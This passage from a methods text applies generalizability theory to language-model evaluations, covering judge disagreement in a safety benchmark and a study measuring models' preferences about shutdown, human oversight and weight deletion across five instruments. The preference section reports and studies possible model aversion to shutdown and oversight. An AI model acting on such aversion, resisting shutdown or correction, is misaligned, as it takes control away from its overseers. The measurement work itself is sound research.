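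The fluency shares also depend on using raw counts. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 listed more than 150 ideas per response on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 14, so a 10% change is more than 15 ideas for the first two and fewer than two for Gemini. The models that list the most ideas can therefore account for most of the variance between draws. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that a model designed for counts would be more appropriate, but report that their qualitative conclusions held up in sensitivity analyses. Taking logarithms, as *The Dice Roll Method* does with its own counts, would make a 10% change roughly the same size for every model and could give quite different shares.

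## Choosing how many items, prompts and draws to use

The study of 20 freedom items produced four variance components: 0.08 for items, 0.01 for prompts, 0.04 for item by prompt and 0.10 for draws. A D-study uses these components to estimate the variance under other designs. It divides each facet's variance by the number of conditions averaged over, and each interaction's variance by the number of combinations averaged over.

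### The order of one model's values

Suppose the researcher wants to know on which items the model leans most strongly towards freedom. The items are then the objects of measurement. With $n_v$ prompts and $n_d$ draws from each, the generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{iv}}{n_v} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_d}{n_v n_d}}$$

If the budget allows ten calls per item, the researcher could take all ten draws from one prompt, for a coefficient of $0.08/(0.08+0.04+0.01)$, or 0.62. Taking two draws from each of five prompts raises the coefficient to $0.08/(0.08+0.008+0.01)$, or 0.82. Both designs collect ten answers per item, so the draw term stays at 0.01, and the gain comes entirely from dividing the item-by-prompt term by five.

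With one prompt, even unlimited draws would raise the coefficient only to 0.67. Four prompts with one draw each give 0.70, using four calls per item.

The dependability coefficient adds $\sigma^2_v/n_v$ to the denominator, because a wording that raises every item's rate matters when a claim compares a rate with a fixed threshold, as in "The model favours freedom on taxes more than half the time". The generalizability coefficient is enough for claims that only compare items, such as "The model leans further towards freedom on taxes than on policing". The table gives both coefficients for 20 items, along with the standard error of the model's mean score, which the next part explains.

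| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total calls | Generalizability | Dependability | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.128 |
| 1 | Unlimited | – | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 2 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.075 |

The best design for 200 calls uses ten prompts with one draw each. It can't separate the item-by-prompt component from variation between draws, but the researcher already did that in the G-study and doesn't need to repeat it.

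### The model's mean score

If the claim is about how often the model favours freedom overall, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_v}{n_v} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iv}}{n_i n_v} + \frac{\sigma^2_d}{n_i n_v n_d}$$

For 20 items, one prompt and ten draws, the variance is $0.004 + 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0165$, so the standard error is 0.128. With five prompts and two draws each, the standard error is 0.083. A researcher who counted only the noise from draws would report 0.022 for either design.

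The prompt component makes up 4% of the variance of a single answer but 61% of the variance of this mean. Averaging over 20 items and 200 draws shrinks the other components, but the prompt component doesn't shrink because there is only one prompt. So a researcher can't use a component's share of the variance in single answers to judge how much it will matter in the final result.

Adding items does not help with this either, because with one prompt the standard error cannot fall below 0.10, the square root of the prompt component. Suppose the researcher asks each item once and calculates an ordinary 95% interval from the spread of the item scores. That interval would include the model's average over all wordings about 84% of the time with 20 items, but about 16% of the time with 2,000, because adding items narrows the interval around the average for one particular wording.

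These figures apply when the 20 items are a sample from a larger set. If the claim is only about these 20 items, the first term drops out and the standard errors are 0.112 with one prompt and 0.054 with five.

### Adding costs

So far, a new prompt has cost nothing. In practice someone has to write it and check that it still asks the same thing. If this costs $c_v$ per prompt and each call costs $c$, the best number of draws per prompt for measuring a profile is

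$$n_d = \sqrt{\frac{c_v}{n_i\,c} \times \frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_{iv}}}$$

At $20 per prompt and 1 cent per call, the best number of draws for the 20 freedom items is about 16. Five prompts with two draws per item under each prompt would cost $102 and give a coefficient of 0.82. Increasing the draws to 16 would add $14 and raise the coefficient to 0.90. If each item were instead a long agent task at 50 cents per call, the best number would be about two.

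New items also cost money, but they can be worth it if the aim is to estimate a mean. Forty items, with five prompts per item and one draw per prompt, take the same 200 calls as the earlier designs and lower the standard error to 0.069.

### When another model scores the answers

When a model writes a paragraph about freedom and safety, researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to determine which value the paragraph favours. The judge is a further facet, because a different judge might have given a different verdict. Some judges may score more answers as favouring freedom than others do, which is the judge component. Judges may also differ on particular answers, which is the item-by-judge component. There are also two kinds of draw, because the first model could write a different paragraph and the judge could score the same paragraph differently. Scoring one paragraph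 ten times averages out only the variation in the judge's scoring.

Suppose the item-by-judge component in the freedom study were 0.04. With five prompts, two draws and one judge, the coefficient for the profile would fall from 0.82 to 0.58, and using three judges would raise it to 0.72. However, a researcher with only one judge would calculate a coefficient of 0.87, because the data could not separate the judge's peculiar reactions to particular items from real differences between items.

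*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing of New York University, studies this facet in detail. The statistical model is an extension of the one used here. With $h$ for temperature and $j$ for judge, a score breaks up as

$$X_{ivhjd} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_v + \tau_h + \lambda_j + \nu_{iv} + \nu_{ih} + \nu_{vh} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{vj} + \epsilon_{ivhj} + \nu_{d:ivhj}$$

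The term $\epsilon$ collects all higher-order interactions, and the last term is the individual draw. Items and prompts are random effects, while temperature ($\tau_h$) and judge ($\lambda_j$) are fixed effects. Messing argues that temperatures are not interchangeable the way wordings are. Their effects are not linear, so the variance at 0.7 does not predict the variance at 1.2, and an answer at temperature 0 is produced by a different procedure than a sampled answer. Researchers also choose a few settings deliberately, which leaves too little data to estimate how much results vary across settings in general.

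The D-study formula adds three judge terms to the variance of the mean:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{vj}}{n_v n_j}$$

It also divides the draw term by the number of judges. The first new term measures the spread between the chosen judges. A fixed panel of judges contributes no error to its own average, but Messing includes this term as a compromise, to show how much the result depends on the judges chosen. For a researcher who wants the result to hold for other judges, the term is too small on average, because it divides the squared differences by the number of judges instead of by one less. With three judges, it captures on average only two thirds of the variance among judges in general.

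### The safety study

Messing gave 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories, to four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1). Three responses were unusable, which left 141. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified each response as safe or unsafe. Each judge did this eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

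The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 44% of the random variance in a single verdict, more than any other source. Differences in how often the judges said "safe" overall accounted for only 0.8%. In the overall safe rate, however, these differences accounted for 44% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction for 17%, because the rate averages over 141 responses but only three judges. The same reasoning applies to the prompt component in the freedom study. Variation between repeated verdicts accounted for 21% of the variance in a single verdict and less than 0.5% in the overall rate.

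The item-by-judge share rises from 44% to 87% on the log-odds scale, which Messing takes as confirmation that the interaction dominates. But the logistic model fixes the draw variance at 3.29, and the draws' share was only 1.8%, which implies that the interaction has a standard deviation of about 13 log-odds units. A change of 5 units moves a rate from 50% to over 99%. A standard deviation this large suggests that each judge nearly always gave the same verdict on a given response, in which case the data barely limit how large the log-odds can be. For planning, the 44% is more useful because the benchmark reports a rate.

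To test whether better judges agree more, Messing had three panels of three judges score the same 24 responses. The item-by-judge share was 24% for the original panel, 28% for a panel of open-weight models and 61% for a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that disagreement does not come only from weak judges. The shares do not reliably show how much any panel disagrees, though, because the original panel's share was 44% on the 141 responses and 24% on these.

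### How often the intervals failed

Messing then treated each of the 45 combinations of one wording, one judge and one temperature as a separate study. For each combination, Messing calculated an ordinary 95% interval from the spread of the item scores and a fuller one that included the other variance components, then checked whether each interval contained the average over all combinations. Messing did this for the safety verdicts, for 1-to-5 ratings of how conservative 150 free-text answers were, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with correct answers and no judge. For MMLU, the target was each tested model's own average.

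| Task | Ordinary standard error compared with the fuller one | Ordinary intervals that contained the target | Fuller intervals that contained the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% smaller | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 43% smaller | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 41% smaller | 49% | 93% |

Roughly half of the researchers measuring ideology would have published an interval that missed the target. The test is also lenient, because the target is an average over the same items, so the intervals did not have to allow for new items, and because the study estimated the variance components from the same data it used for the check.

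Ordinary intervals became less reliable with more data. Messing sampled from 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Ordinary intervals based on one judge and one wording performed well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs only 79% of them contained the target. When the intervals accounted for variation across judges and wordings, at least 95% contained it.

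A wider interval does not always solve the problem. The study also had judges compare two answers and pick the more conservative one. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The average of 34% describes Haiku and Gemini badly. Messing left this task out of the coverage table because the judges had no common quantity to estimate. The order of the answers was part of the cause. In a pilot, the judges picked the second answer about 81% of the time, and they still picked it 66% of the time after the study balanced the order.

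### What the money buys

For the safety study, Messing projected the standard error of 360 designs and compared them with the usual practice of using one wording, one judge and one verdict for each of the 141 responses. Three wordings and three judges would require nine times as many verdicts and cut the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions, would require 120 times as many verdicts as the usual practice and cut the standard error by only a further 5%. Using fewer responses and more judges would lower the standard error by 9% without requiring more verdicts.

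An appendix to the study instead recommends doubling the number of items for the same task, to reduce the variance by 38.7%. The appendix's formula leaves out the judges' own term, $\sigma^2_j/n_j$, and a D-study can't show the benefit of reducing a source of error that its formula omits. With this term included, the main terms that shrink with more items make up about 38% of the variance, so doubling the items would remove only about a fifth of the variance.

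On MMLU, repeating every call three times wasted two thirds of the budget. Under the D-study's plan, the budget went first to more questions and then, once all 200 were in use, to more wordings. With a large budget, this halved the typical error. On the Chatbot Arena data, averaging over five wordings and three judges raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 74.9%. Averaging can make scores more accurate when the judges' mistakes differ, but it does not remove a bias they all share.

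### How large a pilot has to be

A D-study needs estimates of the variance components, which usually come from a pilot. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, with one judge at one temperature, for a minimum of 450 calls. 180 calls may be enough for a rough idea of which component is largest.

To test this, the study planned the ideology measurement from a subset of its data, with 30 items and three wordings. The subset had 4,050 calls for each scoring method and would have cost $16, compared with 54,000 calls and $75 for the full run. The subset correctly identified the largest component for both methods. The projected variance was within 6% of the full result when judges compared two answers and 26% too low when they gave ratings. Since the subset was part of the full data, a separate pilot would probably have done somewhat worse.

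Three wordings in a pilot are enough for planning to report a profile but far too few for planning to report a mean. With 30 items and three wordings, the estimate of the item-by-prompt component, the one that matters for a profile, has 58 degrees of freedom and is reasonably precise. The estimate of the prompt component, which dominates the error of a mean, has only two. A researcher planning to report a mean therefore needs many more wordings in the pilot, though each can have fewer draws. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals based on three wordings covered the truth only 80% to 90% of the time, and a bootstrap corrected the undercoverage.

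A pilot on one model is also a poor guide to how wide the interval will be for another, though it can suggest what to add. In a simulation with one low-noise and one high-noise model, widths projected from the low-noise model to the high-noise one were off by 55% to 59%, and widths projected the other way were off by 127% to 154%. Using these projections to decide what to add still led to the wrong choice only 9% to 13% of the time.

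### Limits of the safety study

The study's main limitation for estimating dispositions is that each tested model answered each prompt only once. The eight repetitions were repeated verdicts on the same text, so the study does not measure how much the models' answers would vary. The 94% safe rate is also an average over four models, and the analysis does not separate a judge's leniency towards one model from its other disagreements about particular responses.

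The main analysis codes safe as 1 and unsafe as 0 in a linear model. Messing considers this adequate for rates between 30% and 70% and did not simulate rates above 90%, but the rate in the safety data is 94%. All the tasks are in English. The analysis also does not show whether the items cover the subject. For example, a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech could give very precise results that miss part of the problem.

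### Why the advice seems to conflict

Wang found that averaging several draws per question greatly improves comparisons between models, while Messing found that repetitions add almost nothing, and the freedom example supports using more prompts. These recommendations are compatible because the best choice depends on which component of variance is largest in the final result and whether the models are answering the same items.

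Take two models with the components from the freedom study, and suppose that three quarters of the item, prompt and item-by-prompt variance is common to both. If both models answer the same 20 items in the same wording, this common part cancels in the difference between their means, while the noise from draws remains. With one prompt and one draw per item, the variance divides up like this:

| Source | One model's mean | Difference between two models |
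|---|---|---|
| Item | 19% | 11% |
| Prompt | 48% | 28% |
| Item by prompt | 10% | 6% |
| Draws | 24% | 56% |

Going from one draw to ten lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.134 to 0.095, but it lowers the standard error of the single mean only from 0.145 to 0.128. With ten draws, prompts are the largest source of error in both columns, and more draws would be a waste of money in either study. If the two models had answered different items in different wordings, none of the error would have cancelled, and the standard error of the difference with one draw would have been 0.205.

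Wang's analysis compares draws with questions but has no term for prompts, so it cannot show whether new wordings would have helped more. In Messing's safety study, the overall rate already averages over thousands of verdicts, so further repetitions would remove little noise. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab simulates several models taking the same long benchmark. In that simulation, the effects of prompts and items largely cancel, and disagreement between raters is the largest source of error that a researcher can fix.

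The spread among the objects matters too. In *The Dice Roll Method*, five runs give a coefficient of 0.96 for distinguishing 250 different questions by how many brands a model names in its answer. For five versions of a single question about gifts, put to Gemini, five runs give only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. An earlier version of that paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone, but its author, who is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, withdrew them after finding that they rested on synthetic data. The replacement is a rule for reaching a coefficient of 0.80:

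$$n_d = 4 \times \frac{\text{variance between draws}}{\text{variance between cells}}$$

The point estimate of 0.27 implies about 54 runs per version. The upper end of the interval implies about 19, and at the lower end no number of runs would be enough.

The rule is sound for the facets it includes. For the freedom items in one wording, where the variance between cells is 0.12, it gives 3.3 draws, so the researcher would take four. The coefficient would then be 0.83 for repeating the study in that wording, but 0.55 for repeating it in other wordings.

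## A worked case: AI preferences measured in five ways

The D-studies so far have varied items, wordings, draws and judges, but each used only one instrument. That is a serious gap for research on what AI models prefer, because most research groups have built their own instruments. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found highly coherent preferences. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offered models points in a game at some disadvantage to themselves and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations tested. The two studies also used different models and different outcomes, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement.

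*How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, an August 2026 study by independent researcher Jason Hung, used five instruments to ask the same eight models about the same 15 outcomes, with five repeats of each, at temperature 1.0. The outcomes all concern the possible interests of an AI system, and include shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work, free time and the deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The answers could have practical consequences because Anthropic promised in November 2025 to question its models before retiring them and to publish their answers.

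### The five instruments

| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two described states | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Plays for points, where the best-paid option has a cost rated by a number | Cost at which it gives up the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the cost described in words | Cost at which it gives up the points |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth how much of another | Logarithm of the rate |
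| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to choose | Utility |

The forced choice uses Mazeika and colleagues' wording, and the numerical ramp uses Mikaelson and colleagues'. In the ramp, the model is told to maximize its points. It picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but if it picks 3 it will also experience, for example, a period of human oversight, whose length is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). A model that dislikes oversight should stop picking 3 at some point as the rating rises.

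For the two instruments based on pairs, Hung fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as $x$ pulls ahead.

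Each repeat is a complete pass through an instrument, so it contains more information than a single draw. One pass through the numerical ramp took 75 calls, with five levels of cost for each outcome.

Utilities, cost levels and the logarithms of rates have no common unit, so Hung standardized the scores within each combination of model and instrument by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized score shows how willing a model is to accept one outcome compared with the other 14. Standardizing also sets the variance components for model, instrument and their interaction to zero, so the study can't show whether one model is more accepting than another overall.

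### The components and the coefficient

| Source | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual (repeats) | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

In Hung's analysis, the signal is the model-by-outcome component, which reflects differences between models' profiles that hold across instruments. The three-way component reflects differences that change with the instrument. For example, a model might avoid shutdown more strongly than other models in a forced choice, but less strongly on a ramp.

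With five instruments and five repeats, the D-study formula gives

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.348$$

Unlimited repeats would remove only the last term and raise the coefficient to about 0.42. A coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 instruments with five repeats each, or about 28 with unlimited repeats.

The instrument share is the three-way component divided by the sum of that component and the signal, $0.1963/(0.1963+0.0279)$, or 87.6%. The remaining 12.4% is the signal's share, so without noise between repeats, the model-specific parts of two profiles from different instruments would correlate at about 0.12.

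Hung also gives a coefficient of 0.051 for a study with one instrument and says the published studies used this design. That figure assumes a single pass, but Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times. Ten passes would give 0.11, which is still very low.

The 0.348 applies to a narrower claim than it first appears to. It covers only what is distinctive about a model, and leaves out the preferences that the models share. If the claim is simply that one model minds repetitive work less than shutdown, the shared preferences count as signal too, and the instrument's effect on all models counts as error:

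$$\frac{0.1883 + 0.0279}{0.1883 + 0.0279 + \dfrac{0.3124 + 0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.65$$

By this calculation, about 11 instruments would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 for a single model's profile. The figure of 38 applies to showing how that profile differs from those of other models.

### The comparison with simulated data

Some of the 87.6% could come from the scoring, because the instruments are not equally precise. Hung tested this by simulating 200 studies of the same size. Each simulated model had one fixed profile that determined its answers on all five instruments, so there was no true instrument effect. The estimated instrument share still averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5%. The highest value in any simulation was 44.2%, about half the real figure, so unequal precision is not a plausible explanation for the full 87.6%.

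The check would be less reassuring if the simulated models differed from one another more than the real ones do. The instrument share is a ratio, so a modest instrument effect can make it large when the models have similar preferences. The five models in the main analysis did have similar preferences, with average profiles that correlated between 0.62 and 0.95.

### Differences between outcomes

Hung also analysed each outcome separately, with the models as the objects of measurement. The coefficients varied enormously:

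| Outcome | Model component | Model-by-instrument component | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Weight deletion | 0 | 0.683 | 0 |
| Compute reduction | 0 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Leaving a distressing conversation | 0 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Memory across conversations | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |

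Hung concludes that only human oversight reaches a reliability of 0.80, the level usually expected of measurements used for individual decisions. The zeros for weight deletion and leaving distressing conversations are awkward for policymakers, because Anthropic has already acted on both.

Five models that minded weight deletion equally would also produce a zero, so a zero doesn't mean that the models are indifferent. But weight deletion has the largest model-by-instrument component of the 15 outcomes, so the models differed in ways that changed from one instrument to the next.

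These coefficients are also much less precise than three decimal places suggest, because each depends on the spread among only five models. Assuming normally distributed effects, a 95% interval for human oversight runs from about 0.61 to 0.99. The four zeros were negative estimates that Hung set to zero, and an estimate just below zero is compatible with a true coefficient above 0.8. With 15 outcomes, chance would push some coefficients up and others down, so the table doesn't reliably show which preferences researchers can measure.

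### Five models out of eight

The balanced analysis required a score in every cell, and three of the eight models had gaps. Hermes 3 hit the limit on response length in 32.4% of its responses and lost 30.4% of its scores. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and lost 10.4% of its scores. Its exchange-rate answers were also all exactly zero, which left no profile to analyse. Llama 3.1 70B seems to have lost only about five scores out of 375. That was enough to exclude it, although an analysis using REML or a Bayesian model could have included it.

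Only 71.9% of the answers to the exchange-rate questions were usable, compared with 92.3% on the verbal ramp, and the refusals came mainly from one model, so the gaps were not random. The excluded models, Claude and Llama, were also the least typical. Claude's average profile correlated with those of the remaining five at 0.13 to 0.54, and Llama's at 0.42 to 0.60. Leaving them out may have removed some of the differences between models that the study was meant to measure, in which case the estimated signal of 0.0279 is too low. But noise also lowers correlations, particularly for Hermes, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

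Even for the five remaining models, the coefficient of 0.348 has a wide margin of error. An interval based on the F-distribution runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, if the effects are independent and normally distributed. Reaching 0.80 would take 15 instruments at the upper end of that interval and hundreds at the lower end. Resampling whole models, as Gringras did with five models, would probably give an even wider interval, because the F-distribution treats the 15 outcomes as separate evidence.

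Standardization also causes a problem when a profile is nearly flat. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an exchange rate of zero 96% of the time and stayed in the analysis. Dividing by its small standard deviation turned its few nonzero answers into large differences between outcomes. The main result does not depend on Gemini, since the instrument share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out each model in turn.

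### One preference measured badly, or several things measured well

Hung predicted that all the instruments would at least agree in direction. In profiles averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But the two families did not agree with each other. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one.

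The negative correlation may be a mistake. The original verbal ramp covered only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones, and acknowledges that getting its direction wrong could have produced the result. A complete reversal is unlikely because the verbal ramp agrees so well with the numerical one. The instrument share also stays between 81% and 93% when any single instrument is left out.

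The instruments probably measure different things, since random error would not produce strong agreement within families and none between them. In a forced choice, the model only has to say which state is better, but on a ramp it has to disregard an instruction to maximize its points. A model that follows instructions closely might keep taking the points however strong its aversion to shutdown, and Mikaelson and colleagues observed that Claude models were very reluctant to give up the goal of the game.

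If this explanation is right, instrument should be a fixed facet. The three-way component then becomes part of the signal, and one instrument with five repeats has a coefficient of

$$\frac{0.0279 + 0.1963}{0.0279 + 0.1963 + \dfrac{0.3279}{5}} = 0.77$$

So the study measured fairly well what is distinctive about each model under a given instrument. An average over 38 instruments would be more repeatable, but it might combine a willingness to break rules with a dislike of shutdown without describing either. The figure of 38 also depends on new instruments differing from one another about as much as these five do. Variations on forced choice might not differ that much, and a researcher could write dozens of them without learning anything about ramps.

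Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence of what models do outside these instruments. Hung planned a behavioural task but did not build it. In a small comparison posted on the Alignment Forum, a researcher named Tim ranked four models' values from their answers to single questions, then had an AI auditor test the same values in longer conversations. The rankings predicted better than chance which of two values a model would favour, but differences between models carried over to the conversations for only some pairs of models. The test was also fairly easy, because the 20 pairs of values were selected for their large predicted differences.

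### What the published studies mean by coherence

Mazeika and colleagues count preferences as coherent if they fit on a single utility scale. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. A utility scale fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices, and the predictions were better for larger models.

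Mazeika and colleagues sampled repeatedly and varied the order of the options throughout. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they also varied the wording, the option labels, the language and the amount of unrelated software text before the question, and the utilities hardly changed. However, they always used a forced choice. Checking for preference cycles is also a weak test, since a model that always picked the longer description would have none.

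Mikaelson and colleagues call preferences coherent if choices change in an orderly way as a drawback or benefit grows. They tested eight models on six kinds of outcome, for 48 combinations, and sampled each combination 50 times at each of 11 levels. A combination passed if the model's choices changed gradually or switched once. Five passed, 17 showed a "weak" trade-off and 26 showed none. Apart from the draw and the level, the study varied only whether the prompt called this the final round of the game. Each kind of outcome had one wording.

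The 10.4% depends heavily on a strict rule about the shape of the curve. All 17 weak combinations had statistically significant effects large enough to pass, and failed only because their curves were irregular. Some irregularity is inevitable with 50 draws per level. For example, GPT-4o's willingness to accept restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 percentage points over the scale. Even if its true responses followed the smooth curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted, more than half of experiments this size would show at least one reversal. Counting all 17 as coherent would raise the total to 46%.

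The only gradual response in the study came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also on capability restrictions. That prompt defines its scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently by mistake, and because the study used only one wording of it, we can't tell how much this mattered.

A stricter definition can change the conclusion even when the instrument stays the same. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the forced choice and wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best. Models choosing between two versions of the same outcome picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard. In an example from the lab's web summary (MINT, *Incoherent Values?*), GLM-4.5 was more likely to choose ten minutes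 of human happiness over an alligator's life when the happiness was described as *mild*.

This test has its own weakness, because a model whose choices never change across the seven versions also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score (80.1%) but the smallest share of sequences with a reliable upward trend (58%).

The definition also affects whether coherence appears to grow with capability. Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with size. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles instead and found fewer in more capable models. Its 20 models had to start work on whichever task they chose, so their choices were not purely hypothetical.

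In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between these contexts, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though sampling noise alone would make this ratio greater than 1. The correlation is high partly because the list includes outcomes as different as nuclear war and receiving small sums of money, whose order is unlikely to change in any context. Among outcomes about saving human lives, the correlation for one model fell as low as 0.42.

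Hung's 15 outcomes are closer together than these, so their order is easier to disturb. The study shows that changing the instrument can reorder them, but not that this caused the disagreement between Mazeika and Mikaelson. A model's forced choices could fit a utility scale almost perfectly, and its choices on a ramp could follow an equally orderly curve, yet the two could rank the outcomes differently. Hung planned to apply Mikaelson and colleagues' definition of coherence to the new data but did not finish the analysis. Calculating both measures of coherence for the same models and outcomes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

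## What Cronbach's alpha says when the rows are runs, personas or models

Researchers who give language models psychology questionnaires usually report Cronbach's alpha, and often take a high alpha as evidence that a model has consistent values. They calculate it from a table with a column for each item and a row for each respondent. Each row is a person in human studies, but in studies of language models it can be a run, a conversation, a persona or a model, and alpha means something different in each case.

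### The formula

For a table with $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_X}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_i$ is the variance of the scores in column $i$, and $\sigma^2_X$ is the variance of the rows' total scores. The variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items, so alpha is zero if the items vary independently. If rows that score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, the totals spread out and alpha rises towards 1.

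Writing $\bar v$ for the average item variance and $\bar c$ for the average covariance, the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar c}{\bar c + (\bar v - \bar c)/k}$$

Now break up each score as in a G-study, into an overall average, a row effect, an item effect and a remainder: $X_{ri} = \mu + \nu_r + \nu_i + \nu_{ri}$. Two answers in the same row have only the row effect in common, so $\bar c$ estimates $\sigma^2_r$ and $\bar v$ estimates $\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{ri}$. This gives

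$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{ri}/k}$$

Cronbach's alpha is the generalizability coefficient with rows as the objects of measurement and items as the only facet. It therefore measures how reliably the items distinguish the rows from one another.

Alpha does not depend on the item effect, because adding the same amount to every score in a column changes the column's average but not its variance. For a single model, however, the item averages are the profile. A preference for honesty over loyalty, for example, is a difference between item averages, so it has no effect on alpha.

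### Rows that are separate runs

Suppose a model answers ten items about freedom, each in a new conversation, and the researcher repeats this 20 times with the same inputs, giving a table of 20 rows. The model chooses "freedom" 90% of the time on every item, so each item has a variance of 0.09. The answers are independent and their grouping into rows is arbitrary, so the variance of the row totals equals the sum of the item variances, 0.90. Alpha is therefore zero, even though the model has a firm and consistent leaning. It would still be zero if the model chose freedom 95% of the time over tradition, 80% over equality and 60% over safety.

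Even when the true alpha is zero, an estimate from real data will not be exactly zero. With 20 runs and ten items, about 95% of estimates would fall between −1.2 and 0.45. Negative estimates are therefore common and don't necessarily mean there is a mistake in the code.

A clearly positive alpha in a table whose rows are runs means something differed between the runs. If the researcher gave each run its own seed but reused it for every question, alpha could reach 1. A change to the company's service halfway through could also raise alpha.

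Using a different wording for each run has the same effect. In the 20-item freedom study, the row variance would be the prompt component, 0.01, and the item-by-prompt and draw components would make up the remaining 0.14. Alpha would be $0.01/(0.01 + 0.14/20)$, or 0.59. Alpha would have been higher if the wordings had shifted the overall rate more.

Researchers can also transpose the table, so that questions are rows and runs are columns. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues did this for two models in *SPATIALAB* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 questions about spatial relations in images. Alpha is then the coefficient given earlier for the repeatability of a profile.

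The 1,000 answers in the freedom study can produce four very different alphas, depending on how the researcher arranges them in a table. In the arrangements with five wordings, each cell is an average of ten answers.

| Rows | Columns | Alpha | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs in one wording | 20 items | About 0 | Some runs favour freedom more than others |
| 5 wordings | 20 items | 0.80 | Some wordings favour freedom more than others |
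| 20 items | 10 runs in one wording | 0.92 | The differences between items would recur in new runs |
| 20 items | 5 wordings | 0.89 | The differences between items would recur in new wordings |

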